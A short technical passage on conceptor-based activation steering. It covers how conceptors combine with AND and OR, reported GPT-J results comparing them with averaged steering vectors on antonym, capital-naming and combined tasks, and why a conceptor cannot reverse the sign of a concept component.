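If C₁ keeps 90% of one direction and 10% of another, and C₂ keeps 90% of both, then AND keeps about 82% of the first direction and 10% of the second, and OR keeps about 95% and 90%.

Postmus and Abreu tested conceptors on one-word tasks in the language model GPT-J. On single tasks, conceptors reached 52% accuracy for antonyms and 82% for naming a country's capital, while adding the average state reached 21% and 32%. Subtracting the model's general average state first narrowed the gap, raising that method's accuracy to 31% and 64%.

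On all three combined tasks tested, such as giving a word's antonym in French, the AND of two conceptors beat the average of two steering vectors. On the French antonym task, it also beat a steering vector computed from examples of the combined task. A conceptor computed from such examples beat the corresponding vector on all three tasks, so part of the advantage comes from using matrices rather than from the AND operation.

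A conceptor is less suited to correcting a concept value. It shrinks the state by different amounts along the conceptor's principal directions and then rescales the result, but it never reverses the sign of a component. If a negative component means "no edema", multiplying by C moves it closer to zero but can't make it positive. A conceptor can make a state resemble a group of examples, but unlike the joint solution, it can't target a chosen score for each concept.
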